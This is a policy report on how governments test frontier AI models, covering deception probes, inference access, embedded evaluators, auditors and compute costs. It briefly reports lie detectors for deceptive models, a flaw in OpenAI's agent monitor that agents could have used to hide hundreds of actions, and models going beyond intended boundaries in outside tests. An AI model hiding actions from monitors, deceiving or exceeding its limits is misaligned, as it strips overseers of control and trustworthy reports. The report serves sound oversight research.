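Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5 regardless of their size or number of queries, so in this task an auditor with only that access can't make up for it with more data or compute. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. Adding the last internal layer raised the result by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. For probes with more than the yes-or-no answer, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

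That is a warning for governments that test models through an API, since a developer could answer from a different version of the model. The comparison is loose because the study used tiny classifiers and swapped the inputs rather than the models. A dishonest developer could also fake the internal layers, although Goyal and colleagues argue that this would be harder than changing an answer.

The lie-detection task used the real language models Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The researchers had roughly 5,000 transcripts for each, in which the model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the internal layer closest to the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 training transcripts.

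Here an auditor could partly make up for missing internal access with more data. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, probes scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 they scored with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer, they scored 0.98. How well data could replace access also depended on the model. Probes that saw only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and on Mistral more data could fully replace the internal layers.

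A developer could therefore offer a compromise for this task by revealing only one layer. But the detectors were much less reliable on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was close to chance. More training data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of lies told on instruction. A government worried about a model that deceives without being told to couldn't yet rely on such a detector.

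The word "compute" also means something much narrower here than it does in a government budget. The largest probe has 200,000 weights and learned from about 580,000 examples. At six operations per weight per example, 100 passes through the data would take

6 × 200,000 × 580,000 × 100 ≈ 7 × 10¹³ FLOP,

which the chip assumed earlier could do in about a fifth of a second. A laptop could handle it. So the finding that extra compute rarely helped detect lies or manipulation says nothing about whether a thousand more GPU-hours would help.

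The number of queries is closer to a token budget, because each query uses inference. But each query here asked for a single answer, while AISI's hacking agents use millions of tokens on one attempt. None of the three tasks measured what a model can do, so the results don't conflict with AISI's finding that larger budgets reveal more ability.

Goyal and colleagues needed full access and known answers to run the experiment, so nobody could repeat it on a closed model without the developer's help. A public laboratory could repeat it on large open-weight models, using tasks closer to its own, and use the results to decide which kinds of access to ask for.

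### Inference supplied by the developer

Free inference can save an evaluator a lot of money. The $400,000 of credits used in the Hugging Face investigation equals 4% of CAISI's allocation for a year. The rate limit of 400 million tokens a minute may have been even harder to replace. At the speed assumed earlier for a trillion-weight model, a public machine would need about 10,700 chips to match it, almost twice as many as Isambard-AI has. This comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its model and the team may not have used the full limit.

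A low rate limit can ruin a test without anyone formally refusing access. In the hypothetical EU test, running at a tenth of the required speed would have stretched 20 days of work to 200. If the tasks also have time limits, agents that spend hours waiting for the server will fail, and the tester may mistake the failures for a lack of ability.

Safety filters can have a similar effect. OpenAI's cyber filters at first interfered with the investigators' analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and they called that version crucial to their work. Evaluators who learn of such a problem on the last day have no time to negotiate.

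Logging can expose secret questions in a capability test. When a company is under investigation, logging can also show it which leads the investigators are following before they have decided what to report.

Developers can also withdraw access they have already granted. OpenAI had a good security reason to shut down the main model after the attack, but doing so also stopped outsiders from testing their explanations on it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners. After an accident like that, a developer could reasonably suspend a tester's access, even in the middle of an evaluation.

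Gifts may also affect an evaluator's judgement. Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good relations with developers. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and admit that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A government that paid for its own tokens would avoid one source of pressure.

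### Secure remote access

Some of the conflict over access comes from developers' fear of losing control of their models. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues use this case to illustrate accidental exposure, one of seven security risks they identify in outside testing. The others include theft, tampering, stolen passwords and access that stays open after the work ends. Their study draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

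A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting testers work on them remotely, much as researchers do with models on the National Deep Inference Fabric. The developer can limit each account to the tools it needs, keep a record of its use and close it on an agreed date. Hurel and colleagues classify such measures as technical, procedural or contractual, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

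Remote access leaves the developer in control of the machine and its logs. Closing accounts promptly after testing improves security but makes replication harder, unless the developer keeps an encrypted copy of each tested version and restores access to it on request.

Technical methods may eventually protect both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. In principle, a tester could question a developer's model inside an enclave without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that some require everyone to be online at the same time.

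Hurel and colleagues also left government regulators out of their study. Giving access to officials who have a legal right to enter a company's systems raises different questions, such as who is liable for a leak, and a framework built for voluntary partners may not cover them.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already tried a version of this over the summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

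The pair found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Outsiders with an API and unlimited tokens would have had little chance of finding flaws in internal software they couldn't see. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

Later arrangements differ widely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the research laboratories Transluce and Goodfire as partners. The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

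| Arrangement | Team and length | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pilot | Two researchers, three weeks | Escorts, and OpenAI's own devices | A broad summary; evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
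| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff they meet | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's assignment shows why an evaluator might accept such limits. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developer, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. An outsider with enough inference compute could test the second claim. Testing the others depends largely on training data, internal records and monitoring systems, which more compute can't provide.

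METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. OpenAI concedes that this task is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may improve safety, but it is closer to consulting than auditing.

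Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company in many cases approves each member of the team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the partners but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who recalls auditors haggling over small improvements in access despite the public pledge.

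OpenAI calls the programme a first phase and says assessors will see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data. Companies also fear that evaluators could reveal trade secrets to rivals, a reasonable concern when the same organisation works for several of them. But it is a better reason for redacting a training method than for choosing which employees an evaluator may meet. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to the original pledge.

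Neither company has yet named a government body as an embedded evaluator. AISI or CAISI could ask to send staff, who might learn things they could not learn with any amount of public compute. But staff working on the developer's computers could not pursue classified questions there.

### Private auditors

Governments could leave more of the testing to private firms. When Scale AI agreed in early 2025 to develop tests with the US institute that later became CAISI, it argued that private testing would spare governments the cost of building their own infrastructure. The company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* says developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale was selling the service, but sharing results could save a small country a lot of money. An error in one test would also mislead every government that relied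 on it.

Payment is a more serious concern. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A critical report from Faculty could put Accenture's much larger commercial relationship with Anthropic at risk.

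The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. METR alone has investigated OpenAI's incident, placed staff inside Anthropic and taken on the new work at OpenAI. It is also investigating Anthropic's own incidents, and AISI planned to have it review the British accident in July. If METR fell out with a developer or ran short of staff, several forms of oversight would suffer at once.

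Licensing auditors, as the American discussion draft proposes, could attract more firms and set minimum standards, though training people would take time. A government could also choose and pay the auditor itself, as the European Commission can. The government would then have to budget for tokens as well as fees.

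## Whether the gap between governments and developers is widening

In 2019 the world's most powerful AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had about 28,000 chips and served scientists in many fields. By March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times the power of Summit. Governments will probably fall further behind in hardware. Whether they also fall behind in testing depends mainly on how much compute a test takes, which follows a different trend from hardware.

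### Public and private machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, about half of it from more chips and half from faster ones. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year for the leading company machines and 1.9-fold for the leading public ones, so the gap between them widened by about 40% a year. Companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%.

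The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. This limited coverage probably doesn't explain the shift. Companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the true corporate share may be even higher.

Much of the difference is due to spending. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan in the US, cost about $600 million each. Even so, El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's performance in March 2025.

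Company machines have since grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), and xAI's Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a technical paper on the British machine, gives its power use as under 5 MW, so Colossus 2 uses about 190 times as much.

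The gap in computing capacity is larger than the gap in electrical power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to match 1.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026. Each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips is roughly equal to one H100, so Colossus 2 would have about 260 times as much computing capacity.

| Machine | Capacity in H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | 3,500 | 13 MW |
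| Isambard-AI, 2025 | 5,400 | Under 5 MW |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW |
| Colossus 2, expected for 2026 | 1.4 million | 946 MW in November |
| AIRR, planned for 2030 | About 109,000 | About 23 MW (rough estimate) |
| Leading machine in 2030, if the 2019–2025 trend continues | 20 million | 9,000 MW |

The British government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, which is an average growth rate of

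20^(1/5) ≈ 1.8 times a year.

At 2.5-fold a year, the leading machine would grow about 98-fold over the same five years. The ratio between them would therefore widen by a factor of

2.5⁵ / 20 ≈ 4.9.

If the record kept doubling every seven months, the ratio would grow about 19-fold. That is less likely, because few sites could get enough power to keep up that pace for five years.

On these figures, all of AIRR would have about 8% as much capacity in 2030 as Colossus 2 is expected to have in 2026. By comparison, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

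DSIT (2026), then the British science department, described the expansion as "at least twentyfold", so it could be larger. But the official figures count very low-precision arithmetic, and newer chips can work at even lower precision. If the 2030 total counts simpler operations than the 2025 total, AIRR's useful capacity will grow less than twentyfold. The UK government says in the same roadmap that demand for compute at the frontier will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. It doesn't say how it measures demand, but a twentyfold expansion is 500 times smaller.

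Comparing who owns compute exaggerates the gap somewhat, since anyone with enough money can rent it. Anthropic, for example, uses the original Colossus without owning it. Pilz and colleagues say that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics. A government could afford more, but it couldn't match a developer. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Britain expects its spending on AIRR to pass £300 million in 2029, an amount Anthropic already spends in less than four days, assuming $1.30 to the pound.

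### What the hardware gap prevents

Isambard-AI is big enough to train a large model, but not a current frontier model. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Pilz and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves 40% of the theoretical maximum. The whole machine would then sustain

5,448 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

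Outside estimates put the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take Isambard-AI about 107 days. The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take Isambard-AI more than seven years. A machine equal to 1.4 million H100s could train GPT-4 in about ten hours and Grok 4 in about ten days if it were as efficient as Isambard-AI, though efficiency is hard to maintain across so many chips.

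The expanded AIRR could repeat Grok 4's training in about four and a half months if all its machines could work together on a single training run. By the time it could do so, Grok 4 would be five years old. The leading machine that Pilz and colleagues project for 2030 would be about 185 times as powerful as AIRR, so a 100-day training run on that machine would take about 50 years on AIRR.

Studying the effects of training also takes more than one run. Suppose a government suspects that one kind of reward taught a frontier model to hide its actions. A direct test would be to train the model twice, once with that reward and once without it. For a model like Grok 4, this would occupy Isambard-AI for almost 15 years. Developers have much more computing capacity for such experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training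 runs needed, according to Pilz and colleagues.

A month on all of Isambard-AI provides about one-ninetieth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so public laboratories have to experiment on smaller models and judge whether the results apply to larger ones. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate of about fourfold a year and AIRR grows 1.8-fold, the ratio between the compute used to train the largest models and the compute available to public laboratories will more than double every year.

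None of this has much bearing on testing. The large test of an open-weight model described earlier needed 320 chips, about 6% of Isambard-AI, and that share would be the same if Colossus 2 were ten times larger. The share could rise if each test used more compute. If compute per test tripled every year while AIRR grew 1.8-fold a year, the test would take up about 10% of AIRR after one year, 26% after three and 70% after five. AIRR could still run it at the end of the decade, but only if ministers were willing to pause most other users' work.

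### Shortages of power and chips

Companies may struggle to keep growing at this rate. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading machine of 2030 would need about two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect power to be the main constraint. For comparison, Epoch AI (2026) predicts that Colossus 2 will use about 1.5 gigawatts and cost $58 billion when finished.

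If electricity runs short, the largest single machines will grow more slowly, and public machines might not fall further behind. But companies can divide a training run among several sites, as Google reportedly did with an early Gemini model. Comparing individual machines would then understate the gap.

Governments need much less power than developers. The energy efficiency of leading machines has improved by about a third each year. If that continues, a twentyfold expansion of AIRR over five years would need roughly 4.6 times the electricity, or about 23 MW starting from Isambard-AI's 5 MW. The 320 chips for the large test would need about half a megawatt at Colossus's rate of power use, and neither amount should be hard to obtain.

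Getting chips is more likely to be a problem. Epoch AI said in November 2026 that they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeded supply. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including networking and other hardware, so 320 chips would cost about $11 million. A ministry can afford that, but a supplier with orders worth billions has little reason to fill its order first.

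Governments outside the US also face the risk, noted by Pilz and colleagues, that the US could deny chips to foreign projects that threatened its lead in computing. A few hundred chips for testing would hardly threaten that lead, but a public supercomputer large enough to train frontier models might.

A shortage can also affect tests on a developer's servers. When a developer has more paying customers than it can serve, every chip it sets aside for a government tester costs it sales. It may then offer a lower rate limit or a shorter testing period, even if it has nothing to hide.

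### Why prices fall while frontier tests become more expensive

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on sale at the time. They then fitted an equation of the form

log(cost) = a + b × performance + c × time,

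in which c shows how quickly the cost of a fixed level of performance changes.

Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and almost twelvefold a year on a mathematics test. It also fell about fivefold a year on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold annual fall to better methods of building and running models, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

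Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because they follow different models. Suppose the best model costs $1,000 to run through a benchmark this year. Next year, a smaller model might achieve the same score for $150, while the new record-holder costs $3,000 because it is larger and reasons for much longer. A company satisfied with this year's score would save $850, but a government that wants to know what the best model can do would pay three times as much.

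The upper figure of 18-fold is weak evidence about the future. Each benchmark had only five to seven record-holding models. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also arrived during this period and may have caused a single large jump in cost. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

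More recent price data are also less encouraging for buyers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts posted model prices for capability and finds that the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable methods gave falls of 29% to 59%. The adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The chip shortage may be part of the reason, but the paper doesn't test that.

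The fall came mainly from developers releasing better models at similar prices, as they barely cut the prices of models already on sale. The average posted price, unadjusted for capability, rose by about 7% a year. This matters to testers because they have to buy tokens from the newest model at its posted price. If an attempt uses ten times as many tokens as one did last year, the bill rises about tenfold, however good the model is.

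The price of a completed task matters most for a test budget, since it includes the number of tokens used. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August, reported a result for this price, but the November version withdraws it because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, made in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The central estimates ranged from a fall of about 44% a year to a more than twofold rise, depending on the months and method.

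Zhu also cites an Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each level, whereas Zhu covers the whole market. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest costs in the Epoch AI report, so Zhu can't use them to confirm or refute the estimate.

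The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that heavy use of inference could become a lasting economic burden. In reply, a writer at Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, so the burden might not last. Falling costs help a business that needs a particular job done, and a government that wants to check whether cheap open-weight models can now carry out an attack that only the best closed model could manage last year. They don't help much with testing the next frontier model, which may be able to carry out attacks that no model could before.

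The cost of testing can quickly become a problem for a government with a flat budget. Suppose it has $5 million a year for inference, and one run of its full test suite initially costs $100,000. Suppose also that the cost triples each year, which is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for record-holding models.

| Year | Cost of one run | Runs for $5 million (rounded) | Budget needed for 50 runs |
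|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 50 | $5 million |
| 2 | $300,000 | 17 | $15 million |
| 3 | $900,000 | 6 | $45 million |
| 4 | $2.7 million | 2 | $135 million |

In the first year, the government can test 25 models with and without their safeguards, but by the fourth year it can test only one. To keep up its original programme that year, it would have to spend about as much on inference as AISI now receives in total. In the fifth year, a single run would cost $8.1 million, more than the whole budget.

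### Whether governments are being priced out

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that AI safety institutes, like academics and journalists, now run out of money before they run out of technical options. It warns that if only developers can afford reliable tests, they will be the ones judging their own models unless someone else pays.

The argument depends on reliable tests staying expensive, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. Researchers found they could cut the cost of an older set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. For tests of agents, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because even one task can take a long time. There is no general way to cut the cost of tests that require the agent to train new models.

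Repeating each test makes testing more expensive. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of the tasks. A company deciding whether to use that agent needs to know how consistently it succeeds, but a government looking for dangerous abilities may not, because a hacker who can try eight times needs to succeed only once.

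Some of the expense is also avoidable. One project spent $22,000 comparing software set-ups for agents and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Some tests of advanced abilities are also cheap enough for a government to run dozens of times. A single pass of RE-Bench, in which agents do AI research tasks, takes at most 336 H100-hours, or less than $1,000 of computing, not counting the agent's tokens.

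Governments can often start with a cheap version of a test and spend more only if the result is worrying, but the argument also assumes that they have to run the most expensive version every time. If a new model can't complete the first few steps of a simulated attack, a government might reasonably wait before paying for hundreds of week-long attempts. But a low token cap can hide abilities, so the cheap version should always include a few long attempts.

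An attacker's budget is another sensible guide to how much a test should spend. A criminal gang won't spend $1 million on tokens to steal $50,000, so a test of what such gangs could do doesn't need attempts that cost $1 million. The government would have to repeat the test as prices fell, because attacks that were too expensive may become affordable. This guide is less useful for hostile states, which have more money, or for agents running inside a developer, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer already has the compute and may let its agents use much of it.

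Governments could save more by sharing results. According to the article, developers, academics, auditors and journalists all pay for largely the same tests and then publish little more than a final score. It recommends that they publish full records of each attempt in a common format, so that others can spend their money on new questions. AISI and CAISI could do this privately for tests they need to keep secret. But CAISI's pause on publication makes it harder for others to benefit from its work.

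The weakest part of the argument is the claim that public budgets can't keep up. The article compares the cost of tests with a graduate student's travel budget and notes that a study of six models can cost more than $150,000. Such costs are a serious problem for a university, but $150,000 is a small sum for a rich state, and the article gives no figures for the budgets of safety institutes.

Governments have enough money for today's tests. The Institute for Progress, which supports more public testing, calculates that the $84 million needed for a fully equipped CAISI is less than the US military spends in an hour. The programme of long tests described earlier for AISI would cost about $12.8 million a year, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about three hours.

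But governments may not be able to afford this testing indefinitely. If the $426,000 suite of week-long tasks tripled in cost each year, one run would cost about $34.5 million after four years. Thirty runs, enough to test 15 models with and without safeguards, would cost more than $1 billion a year. A large state could still afford that, but it would no longer be a small expense, and smaller countries would have to share the cost or rely on someone else's tests.

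Nobody seems to have published a forecast of what governments will spend on testing. The Institute for Progress estimates what CAISI needs rather than what it will get, and Britain's £300 million for 2029 is for all of AIRR, not just testing. The House bill on CAISI comes closest to a long-term plan, but it would authorise the same $20 million every year until 2032. If test costs tripled annually, that sum would buy less than half a per cent as much testing in the final year as in the first.

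In the near term, slow budgeting is a bigger obstacle than the total cost. The Institute for Progress notes that the administration prepared its $27 million request for 2027 before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both markedly better at hacking. If costs triple each year, a government that sets its testing budget 18 months before spending it will pay about five times as much for a test as it planned.

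The US government has some ways to find money more quickly. The Commerce Department could use its Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. Other agencies could also lend CAISI staff or pay it to run tests for them, but the Institute for Progress regards both of these as stopgaps that wouldn't sustain even a limited version of CAISI.

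Procurement can cause delays even when the money is available. A government may have only a week with a new model, while a public tender can take months. Governments need contracts already in place that set prices for tokens and rented chips and allow much heavier use in some months than in others. Britain's plan to add cloud computing to AIRR for periods of high demand could provide part of this if AISI is allowed to use it at short notice. The finance ministry would also have to accept that testers can't predict their spending, because it depends on which models developers release and how many tokens those models can put to use.
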